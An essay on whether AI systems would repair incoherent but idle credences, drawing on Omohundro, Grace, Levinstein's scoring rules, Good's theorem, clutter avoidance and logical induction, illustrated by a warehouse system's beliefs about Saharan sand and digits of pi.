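Predictions that AI systems will make themselves coherent appeal to practical reasons. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) bases its prediction on "vulnerabilities", which use up an agent's resources without any benefit from the agent's own point of view. Some come from preferences. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste fuel driving in circles. Others come from credences, and Omohundro's example is bets that a bookmaker wins no matter how the roulette wheel spins.

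To illustrate why natural selection leaves such faults in place, he described a bird that came back every day for a month to attack its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car. Evolution would have removed the habit only among birds that lived with shiny bumpers, whereas a self-improving system would look for such faults in advance.

The argument covers credences, but it is doubtful that idle ones count as vulnerabilities under Omohundro's own definition, since they use up only a little storage. In his framework, a memory's sole purpose is to help the system make better decisions later. A system would therefore keep a detailed memory of how to survive a tiger, compress less useful memories, and perhaps forget the least useful ones altogether. By that standard, the two entries about sand are candidates for deletion. Deleting both would end the incoherence, but it would leave the system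 with no opinion about the sand instead of a coherent one. Compression might do better, since storing one entry and calculating the other from it would halve the storage and, as a side effect, make the two coherent.

Yudkowsky's version, on Arbital, also covers probabilities. In one of his examples, a lemma B helps to prove a theorem A. An agent may give a low probability when asked about A alone, then a higher one when asked later about A and B together, because the lemma makes the proof easier to see. Yudkowsky accepts that no agent with limited computing power can avoid every such mistake, so he limits his prediction to large ones that people can foresee.

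Yudkowsky concedes a loophole for harmless incoherence, and claims that nobody could exploit such incoherence to bring about an outcome the agent likes less. The sand credences don't quite fit that claim, because a customer with two tickets could exploit them. They are harmless because no such customer appears. The loophole therefore has to include incoherence that would harm the agent in other circumstances. That makes it much larger, because it then covers any mistaken probability that happens never to be tested during the agent's life. Yudkowsky also notes that a form of incoherence will persist only if the process that produces the agent and the agent's own efforts to improve itself both leave it in place. Training that rewards punctual deliveries would leave the sand credences in place, and so would a system that modified itself only to deliver more punctually.

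Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim. She describes three ways in which coherence arguments could affect an AI system:

- The system may have an incentive to reform itself.
- Its designers, or a selection process that rewards success, may have an incentive to make it more coherent.
- Coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones.

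None of these applies to idle credences. A designer who measures deliveries would see no improvement from making the system's beliefs about Saharan sand coherent, and a rival with coherent beliefs about it would deliver no faster. A designer who wanted to ask the system about the Sahara would have an incentive to make those credences coherent, but they would no longer be idle, because the system's answers would depend on them.

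Grace's comparison of two parked cars works for preferences that favour different actions, but it doesn't extend to these credences. She holds that the pressure depends on what an agent is like inside, including its beliefs, and applies even when its behaviour looks coherent to an observer. In her example, the couple in one car is happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably settle their dispute and drive off. The two entries about sand don't move the system towards any action, so there is no deadlock to resolve.

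A later page by Grace for AI Impacts gives conditions under which the pressure would change an agent without outside intervention. The agent has to be able to detect the incoherence and to alter itself. The possibility of loss has to move it to become coherent, and the realistic chance of loss has to be large enough for it to prioritise the problem. The page discusses preferences, but the conditions carry over to credences. The warehouse system could easily meet all of them except the one about a realistic chance of loss. It can add 0.6 to 0.6, it can edit its own table, and it tries to avoid losing lorry time.

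Another objection is that the theorem often cited in predictions about AI doesn't involve losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet four conditions exactly when the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. Showing that an agent who breaks those conditions would incur losses takes further arguments about how it would behave in a series of trades. Critics reply that a sensible agent could avoid the losses by following a rule, such as never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down.

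This objection is weaker against claims about credences than against claims about preferences, because the Dutch book theorem does connect incoherent credences with losing bets. But the theorem proves only that such bets exist. We must separately assume that somebody offers them and that the agent accepts them. A similar rule would also protect the warehouse system. Before buying a ticket, the system could add the price to what it had already paid for tickets on the same question, and refuse if the total exceeded the most that all those tickets could pay out together. After buying the ticket on "odd" for 0.60, it would refuse to pay another 0.60 for the ticket on "even", without having to change its credences.

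### What self-modification would repair

A system that modifies itself to get better results has a clear reason to correct credences that affect its trades, even if those trades don't look like bets. Suppose the warehouse system gave credence 0.7 to a lorry arriving on time and 0.5 to it arriving late. It could then pay too much for an unloading slot that is useful only if the lorry is on time and a standby driver who is useful only if it is late. The system would lose money in the ordinary course of business, without a bookmaker arranging the trades, and would benefit from making the two credences add up to 1.

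It would have no such motive to find and correct the entries about sand. It might delete them to save space, or leave them alone and rely on a check at the point of sale.

The system might instead find it easiest to change the program that manages its table, so that the credence in any proposition's negation is always 1 minus the credence in the proposition. Applying this rule to every entry could well take less work than sorting the useful entries from the useless ones. The rule would correct the sand credences along with those about lorries, even though only the lorry credences gave the system a reason to adopt it. It would not improve the credences about the digit of pi, which already add up to 1.

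## Weighing the expected cost of incoherence against the cost of repair

The warehouse system would lose twelve minutes of lorry time if a customer sold it both sand tickets at 0.60 hours each. It may assign a very low probability to such a customer ever appearing, but unless that probability is zero, its incoherent credences carry some expected loss. Decision theory offers a way to compare that loss with the resources needed to correct the credences.

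### The expected cost of holding a credence

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, measures what a credence costs in practice, using a theorem that Mark Schervish published in 1989. Suppose that an agent must choose between two options. Option d1 is better if a proposition P is true, and option d0 is better if P is false. Levinstein ignores any loss that the agent would suffer whatever it chose, so the right choice always costs nothing. The remaining losses are:

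| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses d1 | 0 | qW |
| Agent chooses d0 | (1 − q)W | 0 |

W is the stakes, the sum of the two possible losses. An agent with credence x in P expects to lose (1 − x)qW if it chooses d1 and x(1 − q)W if it chooses d0, so d1 has the lower expected loss exactly when x is greater than q.

In Levinstein's example, Alice loses 3 units of utility if she leaves her umbrella at home and it rains, and 2 if she carries it on a dry day. The stakes are 5 and q is 2/5, so she takes the umbrella only if her credence in rain is above 0.4. The choice to exchange q hours for a ticket that returns one hour if P is true has the same structure, with stakes of one hour. An agent who takes the ticket loses q hours if P is false, and one who refuses it misses a net gain of 1 − q hours if P is true.

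An agent usually doesn't know which decisions it will face. Levinstein represents its expectations by a support function:

m(q) = p(q) · E(W | q)

Here p(q) is the probability density that the agent assigns to facing a decision with threshold q, and E(W | q) is the stakes it expects in such a decision. If P is true, an agent with credence x chooses wrongly whenever q is x or higher. If P is false, it chooses wrongly whenever q is below x. Adding up the losses over all thresholds gives the expected cost of credence x in each case:

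- If P is true: g1(x) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq
- If P is false: g0(x) = ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq

By Schervish's theorem, g1 and g0 together form a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent never expects another credence to score better than its own. If m is positive almost everywhere, the rule is strictly proper, so the agent expects every other credence to score worse.

For an agent with credence x, the expected cost of credence y is x · g1(y) + (1 − x) · g0(y). Its derivative with respect to y is (y − x)m(y). Where m is positive, the expected cost therefore falls as y rises towards x and increases once y passes x. Changing y makes no difference where m is zero.

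If m has the same value c at every threshold, the integrals are easy to solve:

- g1(x) = c(1 − x)²/2
- g0(x) = cx²/2

The Brier score of a credence is its squared distance from the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. If the support function has a constant value c, the expected loss is c/2 times the Brier score. Levinstein illustrates this with a bet that pays $2 if a proposition is true, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. Here c is 2, so the expected loss in dollars equals the Brier score.

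If m is zero everywhere, both integrals are zero for every x. All credences then score alike, so an agent that is certain no decision will depend on P has nothing to gain by changing its credence in P. However, m describes the agent's expectations, not its actual future. A system might expect sand contracts that never arrive, and so see some value in repairing credences that never inform a choice. It might also be wrongly certain that no contracts will arrive.

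### The price of repairing the Sahara credences

Levinstein mentions the Sahara himself. People are much more likely to face a bet on rain than on whether the desert has an odd number of grains of sand, so he gives credences about rain more weight in scoring a person's credences as a whole. In the warehouse system's case, suppose that m has the same small value c for "odd" and for "even". These are the Brier scores of four pairs of credences, summed over the two propositions:

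| Credences in odd and even | Number is odd | Number is even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the score by 0.02 whether the number is odd or even. Multiplying this by c/2 gives a reduction of 0.01c. Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 would also make the system coherent, but it would raise the score if the number were even. The only coherent pairs that lower the score in both cases give "odd" a credence between about 0.49 and 0.51.

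Suppose that, for each proposition, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a customer will offer a one-hour ticket at a price drawn at random between 0 and 1. Then c is 0.001, and the repair would save 0.00001 hours of lorry time, or 0.036 seconds. If finding and correcting the entries would delay the lorries by 0.0001 hours, or 0.36 seconds, the repair would use ten times as much time as it saved, so the system should leave its credences alone. With that delay, repair saves time overall only if c is above 0.01.

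The saving from repair also depends on the size of the incoherence. When two credences add up to 1 + d, subtracting d/2 from each gives the nearest coherent pair and saves cd²/4. If the sand credences were 0.51 and 0.51, d would be 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the repair would save a hundredth as much. A bookmaker's profit shrinks only in proportion to d, because he picks prices that exploit the incoherence. The saving shrinks faster because prices set at random rarely fall between 0.50 and 0.51.

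On these figures, repair can still be worthwhile for a credence that is almost idle. A computer can subtract one number from another in far less than 0.036 seconds, and if the whole repair delayed the lorries by less than that, it would be worthwhile even when c was 0.001. But if c is exactly zero, the system has no motive to make the repair, however low the cost, because a free repair would leave it no better off and any other repair would leave it worse off.

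### Credences on the same side of a threshold

Real support functions are rarely constant. Levinstein notes that a homeowner with credence 0.01 that her house will burn down will probably pay far more for insurance than one with credence 0.0001. But credences of one in a million and one in ten million are practically equivalent, because a homeowner with either one acts as if there will be no fire.

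For the Sahara credences, the saving from moving to 0.5 and 0.5 is:

∫ from 0.5 to 0.6 of (2q − 1) m(q) dq

This formula holds if m is the same for both propositions, and it includes only thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose the only customer who might ever come sells tickets for 0.55 hours each. With credences of 0.6, the system would buy both tickets, spending 1.10 hours and getting one hour back. With credences of 0.5, it would buy neither, so the repair would save it 0.10 hours. If the customer charged 0.90 hours each instead, the system would refuse both tickets with or without the repair.

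Even a credence that the system uses every day can be part of a harmless incoherence. Suppose the system has credence 0.5 that a lorry will be late and 0.6 that it will be on time, and it calls in a night shift whenever its credence in "late" is above 0.2. The credence in "late" affects the decision, since the system would not call in the shift if that credence were 0.1. But correcting the pair to 0.45 and 0.55 would not change the decision, because 0.45 is also above 0.2. An agent that cares only about results has a motive to repair an incoherence only if the repair might move a credence across a threshold that affects its choices.

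### What the calculation assumes about the agent

Levinstein aims to explain why an agent would evaluate credences with a strictly proper scoring rule. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and has coherent credences, because it would otherwise be open to Dutch books. His result is therefore not an independent argument for coherence.

The Sahara calculation needs a weaker assumption, that the system has a coherent estimate of how likely customers are to offer tickets, and at what prices. The comparison doesn't rely on the system's opinion about the sand, because the repaired credences score 0.50 and the originals 0.52 whichever way the number turns out. If the system's credences about its customers were incoherent too, it might have no single value for c.

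Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* describes an argument from Pettigrew that does start from incoherent credences. The argument uses scoring rules to measure how well credences guide choices between two options. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is guaranteed to score better. However, Konek's proof that these measures are strictly proper assumes that every range of possible decisions has positive weight. An agent that is certain it will never make a decision about the sand gives those decisions no weight, so the guarantee doesn't apply to its credences about the sand.

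Incoherence also makes it unclear which credence will guide a decision. Suppose a customer offers a ticket on "odd" for 0.50 hours. The system buys the ticket if it looks up its credence in "odd", which is 0.6, but refuses if it subtracts its credence in "even" from 1 and gets 0.4. The score of 0.52 assumes that each credence guides the decisions about its own proposition. If the system always looked up "odd" and worked out "even" by subtraction, it would already act like an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, so correcting the unused entry for "even" would save nothing.

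### Good's theorem and the value of computation

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by receiving free information before it chooses. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses, A and B. You can decline to bet, or you can bet on either horse, winning $1 if it wins and losing $2 if it doesn't. You think the horses are equally likely to win, so either bet has an expected value of −$0.50 and you should decline. But you also think that A has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain and B has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. If you hear an accurate weather forecast first, you can bet on the favoured horse and expect to gain 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = $0.25.

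To prove the theorem, let a* be the option that is best before the agent learns anything. Let P(e) be the probability of learning e, and EU(a | e) the expected utility of option a given e. The expected gain from learning first is:

Σ P(e) · [maxₐ EU(a | e) − EU(a* | e)]

The best option after learning e is at least as good as a*, so no bracket is negative, and neither is the expected gain. If a* remains the best option after every possible result, every bracket is zero, and so is the expected gain. The information is then worthless to the agent because it would never change the choice.

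In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms extends Good's theorem to an agent that changes its credences just by thinking. He requires the agent to regard the change as a form of learning, so that its present credence equals the average of the credences it might end up with. The warehouse system doesn't meet this condition if it knows that the repair will lower both its credences from 0.6 to 0.5, so the theorem doesn't show that it should expect to gain from the repair. But even for an incoherent system, a repair that changes none of its choices doesn't improve its results.

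Researchers in artificial intelligence apply this reasoning to computation. According to Hay, Russell, Tolpin and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, J. E. Matheson noted in 1968 that an agent can use decision theory to choose its computations as well as its actions. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea and applied it to a program that played the board game Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation: the expected improvement in the agent's decision, if it performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. For a single computation followed by a choice, this is:

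value of computation = E[maxₐ EU(a | result)] − maxₐ EU(a) − cost

The first two terms give the gross value, which equals the expected gain in Good's theorem. If no result would change the choice, the gross value is zero and the net value is minus the cost. The rule is to stop computing and act when no computation has a positive net value. The phrase "continues optimally" matters because a result may be useful only as an input to a further calculation. A computation therefore has zero gross value only if it would change neither the current choice nor any later one.

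*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) uses a medical example to show how thresholds limit the value of thinking. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care has trouble breathing, and a computer must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. Untreated respiratory failure may stop her heart, but unnecessary ventilation may lead to a long hospital stay and a higher risk of pneumonia. The computer should recommend the ventilator only if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold, p*.

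The program calculates upper and lower bounds on this probability and gradually narrows them. In a typical test, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. Once both bounds are on the same side of p*, further computing can refine the probability but can't change the advice, and it delays any treatment. Horvitz and colleagues found in sample cases that the estimate could cross the threshold well before the calculation finished.

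What an agent gives up by computing depends on what else it could do with the time. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which applies theories of how people monitor their own thinking to language models, includes a formula that multiplies the expected computing time by a reward rate. If the warehouse system is idle at three in the morning, it may give up almost nothing by computing. It could then have a motive to correct credences with even a tiny chance of affecting a choice, but still none to correct those it is certain will never affect one.

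Deciding what is worth computing also takes computation. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, points out that an agent that tries to choose its computations perfectly may put more effort into choosing than it saves. He suggests that limited planning of this kind often works better than perfect planning or none. The warehouse system could easily waste more than 0.36 seconds estimating how likely a customer is to ask about the Sahara. A simple rule, such as checking only credences it has used in the past month, would avoid the need for that estimate.

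### When an agent may update badly

Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalise on new information. To conditionalise is to adopt, after learning something, the credences one previously had on the supposition that it was true. Neth argues that even a rational agent should not be fully certain of this, because brain damage or an ordinary fallacy could interfere. He adds that AI agents can malfunction too.

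He gives the example of Ann, who knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline and get nothing. Learning the result of the first toss shouldn't affect her choice. But Ann gives probability ε to committing the gambler's fallacy, in which case seeing heads first would make her 90% confident of tails next, and seeing tails first would make her 90% confident of heads. She would then take a bet worth −$0.50 by her present credences. Learning the result therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, so she is better off not learning it.

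Neth also gives a case in which the information is relevant. A coin has an unknown bias, and seeing the first toss land heads should raise Ann's credence in heads on the second toss from 1/2 to 2/3. A modest bet on heads, which wins or loses $1, would then have an expected value of 1/3 of a dollar. But Ann might overreact and take a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which has an expected value of −$2. If ε is the probability that she overreacts, the expected value of looking is (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is greater than 1/7.

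These cases are about learning, but the same risk applies to a system that edits its own credences. Suppose a faulty repair changed the warehouse system's sand credences to 0.99 and 0.01. They would be coherent, but if odd and even are equally likely, their expected Brier score would be about 0.98, compared with 0.52 before the repair. The successful repair lowers the score by only 0.02. If m is constant, attempting the repair is therefore worse than doing nothing when the chance of it going wrong in this way is more than about 4%, even if it takes no time. If the credences never guide a choice, neither a faulty repair nor a successful one has any practical effect.

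### Leaving or deleting beliefs that serve no interest

The philosopher Gilbert Harman wrote that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". He used this principle of clutter avoidance to argue that people have no obligation to believe everything that follows from their beliefs, because most of those consequences are useless and people have limited mental resources. The principle suggests that the warehouse system should delete its credences about the sand instead of correcting them.

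*In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) discusses a more precise version by the philosopher Jane Friedman. A question is junk for someone at a given time if beliefs or knowledge about it would serve none of their interests, and Friedman's principle forbids them from believing any answer to it. Whether the Sahara has an odd or an even number of grains is junk for the warehouse system, and both of its credences are about that question. Friedman writes about belief, not credence, but limited resources are as much a reason to avoid storing useless credences as useless beliefs.

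Balcerak Jackson and his co-authors reject the principle as a rule about belief. Suppose you believe that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. While you are walking the dog, it crosses your mind to ask whether she will take one, though you have no interest in the answer. You can see at once that she will, and it is hard to say what would be wrong with believing it. They also object to the principle as a rule about which beliefs a person may keep. Someone who has moved house may remember that a burner on her old stove ran hot. She has no use for the information, but there is nothing wrong with remembering it.

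They suggest that any rule against clutter should instead concern which questions people ask. On their view, people ought not to spend time on junk questions, but once one comes up, they may answer it as the evidence supports. This rule would count against the warehouse system searching its memory for incoherent credences about sand, but not against correcting any it happened to notice.

The choice between repairing, leaving and deleting the credences then depends on their costs:

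- *Leaving* them costs nothing now, but the system keeps the expected loss from incoherence and any cost of storage.
- *Repairing* them takes some effort and removes the expected loss from incoherence, but the system still has to store the result.
- *Deleting* them takes some effort and frees the storage, but the system may later have to form an opinion from scratch.

Balcerak Jackson and his co-authors doubt that storage is scarce enough for a few pointless beliefs to matter. They think a better reason to avoid clutter may be that it slows down retrieving useful information. Two numbers in a table are unlikely to slow the warehouse system noticeably, so leaving them alone is probably best. If the system deleted them and a customer then offered a sand ticket, it could quickly settle on 0.5 for "odd" and 0.5 for "even", since it has no evidence favouring either. Deletion would therefore protect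 it from the pair of tickets about as well as repair would. It would be a mistake to delete a credence about a supplier's reliability that took a year of deliveries to form, unless the system were sure that it would never deal with the supplier again.

Coherent credences are no easier for the system to store or retrieve than incoherent ones. A coherent pair of 0.5 and 0.5 takes up as much space as an incoherent pair of 0.6 and 0.6, and neither pair helps the system dispatch lorries.

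### Repairing part of an incoherence

Agents with many connected credences may find full coherence too hard to compute, so it matters whether partial repair helps. In the table of Brier scores, moving halfway to coherence, from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55, lowers the score from 0.52 to 0.505, which is three quarters of the possible reduction. This result depends on a constant support function. If the only possible customer charged 0.52 hours per ticket, moving to 0.55 would save nothing, because the system would still buy both tickets. If the customer charged 0.58, the move would prevent the whole loss.

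Konek discusses an argument by the philosopher Julia Staffel that being less incoherent is better even for agents that will never be fully coherent. Any incoherent credences can be moved towards coherence in a way that is guaranteed to make them more accurate and reduces how much a bookmaker can extract from the agent. Staffel accepts that an agent may still have better uses for its mental energy.

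Konek objects that the amount a bookmaker can extract is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. In an example that he takes from earlier writers, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but he gives credence 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Konek adds a choice between two options with these payoffs:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff, given the true chances |
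|---|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

Option G is better if the probability of heads is below 1/3. If Joshua relies on his credence in heads, he correctly chooses G, but he switches to F once that credence rises past 1/3 on its way to 0.5. If he relies on his credence in tails, he wrongly chooses F, and raising that credence to 0.5 doesn't help, because he would need more than 2/3 to choose G. Moving towards 0.5 and 0.5 can only make this choice worse, although it steadily reduces what a bookmaker could win from him. Joshua should move towards 0.2 and 0.8 instead.

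Konek keeps Staffel's strategy but replaces her measure of practical value with a scoring rule that, like Levinstein's, is built from the decisions an agent may face. He proves that if this rule is similar enough to the rule for accuracy, some small move towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both scores. The Brier score is similar enough to both the logarithmic and spherical scores, two other common rules, but those two are not similar enough to each other. Konek proves the result only for credences in a proposition and its negation, and leaves open why an agent's two rules should be similar.

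The warehouse system has no evidence about the Sahara comparable to Joshua's knowledge of the coin, so moving its credences straight towards 0.5 and 0.5 is a sensible way to improve them. But if it is certain that no decision will ever depend on them, neither a partial nor a full repair improves the system's practical score. This is true even if the system cares a great deal about decisions it will never face. Konek argues that the weights in the practical score must reflect how likely the decisions are, and that weighting them by how much the agent cares would be wishful thinking. A repair would still improve accuracy, but that gives the system a reason to make it only if accuracy matters apart from its results.

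## Logical ignorance about questions that are never acted on

The warehouse system could easily repair its credences about sand, but it has no easy way to repair its ten credences of 0.1 about the quintillionth digit of pi. To be coherent about the digit, it would have to be certain of the correct one.

### Why a coherent agent has to know the digit

Let S be the claim that the digit is 7, and suppose that S is true. A long enough calculation would then prove S from the axioms of arithmetic, so the axioms entail S, and coherence requires:

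c(axioms) ≤ c(S)

If the system is certain of the axioms, it must therefore be certain of S. If S is false, the same argument gives credence 1 to its negation and 0 to S. A credence of 0.1 is incoherent in either case. According to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfect Bayesian has to be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

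They distinguish this logical uncertainty from the empirical uncertainty of someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed. Given enough time, a person could work out the digit of pi by thinking alone, but not how the coin landed or whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand.

Good had recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. Hacking proposed another in 1967, which requires a person to be certain of a logical truth only once they know that it is one. This permits the ten credences of 0.1, because the system doesn't know which digit the axioms entail. It still rules out credences of 0.6 in both "odd" and "even" for the sand, provided the system knows that exactly one of them is true. Hacking's rule probably constrains idle credences the least, since an agent that never thinks about a question will discover few of its logical connections.

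The weaker rules place few limits on the system's credences before it has a proof. The system could give 0.91 to the digit 7 and 0.01 to each of the other nine digits. Those credences also add up to 1 and are consistent with everything the system knows, but it has no grounds for favouring 7.

A more powerful computer could not meet the original demand in full either. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no computable function assigns probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic while giving every theorem probability 1 and giving "A or B" the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever A and B provably exclude each other. Suppose a program could calculate such a function. Another program could then go through the sentences one at a time, keeping either the sentence or its negation so that the list always had a positive probability of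 being true in full. The finished list would be consistent and would settle every question in arithmetic, but Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list.

The best substitute is a function that a program can approach through successive guesses. The guesses eventually settle on the right probability, but no one can tell at any stage how close they are. Mercier and colleagues consider such a function useless for finite beings. Their result concerns arithmetic as a whole, though, and a program can still calculate any particular digit of pi given enough time.

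### The cost of checking a finite list

An agent might aim lower and check only that the credences it has stored are coherent. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies this task for clauses, which are sentences such as "A or B" or "not-A or B". Each clause is given a probability, and the task is to determine whether any probability distribution over the possible combinations of truth values for A, B and so on fits them all.

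One example comes from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. When A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.3, "if A then B" cannot have probability 0.6. A and B are both true with probability at most 0.3, so A is true and B false with probability at least 0.5. The conditional is false in those cases, so its probability is at most 0.5.

Two propositions allow four combinations of truth and falsehood, three allow eight, and n allow 2ⁿ. Fifty propositions already allow more than a quadrillion. An agent can't always avoid this growth by checking a few credences at a time. Suppose that the warehouse system stores opinions about three dunes, where A, B and C are the claims that the first, second and third dunes each have an odd number of grains. It gives 0.5 to each claim. Because of some old error in its database, it is also certain of "A or B", "A or C" and "B or C". These are the eight combinations:

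| Dunes with an odd number | A or B | A or C | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | false | false | false |
| First only | true | true | false |
| Second only | true | false | true |
| Third only | false | true | true |
| Any two, or all three (four combinations) | true | true | true |

To be certain of all three "or" claims, the system has to put all its probability on the last row, where at least two dunes have an odd number. Its credences in A, B and C would then have to add up to 2 or more, but they add up to 1.5. Yet any five of the six credences fit some probability distribution, so checking five at a time would not reveal the incoherence. Without "B or C", for example, the system could give 0.5 to only the first dune having an odd number and 0.5 to only the second and third having one.

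Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, even when every clause has at most two parts, as in the dune example. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to verify and a fast general method for finding them would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to verify. Unless a fast general method exists, the worst-case time grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the list.

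The proof uses credences to represent the puzzle of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Each point gets three claims, one for each colour, and each claim gets a probability of 1/3. The clauses that no point has two colours and that no linked points share a colour get probability 1. If a colouring exists, rotating its colours gives two more, and giving each of the three a probability of 1/3 fits all the assigned probabilities. If no colouring exists, no distribution fits them. A fast test for coherence would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

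Many lists are much easier to check. A polynomial-time method exists if each clause connects at most two propositions and the connections never form a loop. Verifying coherence is also easier than finding it, because a coherent list of m probabilities always fits some distribution that uses at most m + 1 combinations of truth values, and someone who has found those combinations can show them.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) concludes from the NP-completeness result that an agent with limited computing power can't expect its credences to be coherent across groups of every size. The agent can still be coherent up to some group size, because checking groups of credences up to a fixed size takes polynomial time.

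### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. They treat each sentence of a formal language as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Each day the reasoner publishes a price for every sentence, and that price is its credence in the sentence. A slow theorem prover reveals more theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have revealed everything provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic in at most n characters.

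Traders are strategies for buying and selling at the published prices, and a computer must be able to work out each trader's day-n trades in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk only what it had spent before the proof appeared, and from then on it would gain 50 cents a day.

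A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. In ordinary Dutch book arguments, the bookmaker may know any logical fact, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe. A logical inductor faces only bookmakers whose computing power is limited too.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard. Their program simulates the traders, adding more each day, and combines their orders as if they came from one large trader. It then looks for prices at which the large trader wants to buy and sell almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders' orders have to change gradually as prices change. If orders could change suddenly, traders might buy the sentence "my price is below 50 cents" at 49 cents and sell it at 50, and no price would stop them from trading. With gradual changes, they stop trading at some price in between.

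### What holds in the limit and what can fail on any day

Several familiar requirements of rationality follow from the absence of an exploiting trader:

- *Convergence.* The price of each sentence settles down. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- *Coherence in the limit.* The prices on which the market settles obey the laws of probability. Every theorem ends at 1, and if two sentences provably exclude each other, the price of "one or the other" ends at the sum of their prices.
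- *Learning ahead of proof.* Suppose that a program can quickly write down a series of theorems, each with a much longer proof than the last. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n increases, even if its proof won't appear for centuries.
- *Statistical patterns.* Take a series of digits of pi so remote that no efficient trader can predict them. The price of "the nth digit in the series is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

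The market's prices also come to reflect the fact that exactly one of the ten claims about each remote digit is true. The ten prices on day n approach a total of $1 well before anyone can calculate which claim is true. These theorems support the warehouse system's ten credences of 0.1 as a sensible response to ignorance. When the theorem prover reaches a given digit, one price goes to $1 and the other nine go to $0.

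None of this constrains the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days still leaves a logical inductor. The inductor could set every price to zero on the 23rd day, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", and still meet the standard. They acknowledge that the known bounds on how quickly the prices improve are poor, and call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

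This matters for an agent with a finite life. Suppose the warehouse system runs a logical inductor and its owners scrap it after ten years. The standard is compatible with any credences over a finite number of days, so the system could meet it with any credences during those ten years, including 0.6 and 0.6 for the sand. A designer who wanted coherence within ten years would need a guarantee about how fast the prices improve.

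### Shares that never pay

The theorem prover will eventually settle the digit of pi, but some sentences of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved from the chosen axioms. The sand raises a similar difficulty, because a theorem prover can't count grains. One can add O and E to the formal language as symbols that the axioms of arithmetic don't mention, along with the statement that exactly one of them is true, but neither a share in O nor a share in E would ever pay out.

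Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings, including such shares, in every "propositionally consistent" world, meaning every assignment of true and false that respects the meanings of words such as "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem revealed so far true. The holdings have a value in each of these worlds even if no one ever learns which one is actual.

Suppose that the prices of O and E are both 60 cents, and a trader sells one share of each. It collects $1.20 and owes $1 for each share that turns out to be true:

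| World | Amount owed | Value of the trade |
|---|---|---|
| O and E both true | $2 | −$0.80 |
| Only O true | $1 | +$0.20 |
| Only E true | $1 | +$0.20 |
| Neither true | $0 | +$1.20 |

Once the theorem prover proves that exactly one of the two is true, only the middle rows remain. The trade is worth 20 cents in both, although nobody has learned anything about the Sahara. If the trader repeated it daily, the gains would grow without limit at no further risk. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the two prices at 60 cents forever. It could settle on 50 cents each, or on 90 and 10.

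*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would be a market in whether the theorem prover will ever prove each sentence. A share in an unprovable sentence would be worth nothing. If neither a sentence nor its negation has a proof, both prices should therefore fall to zero, though coherent credences in the two add up to 1. This method of valuation produces the total of 1 by counting a trader who owns both shares as having a dollar.

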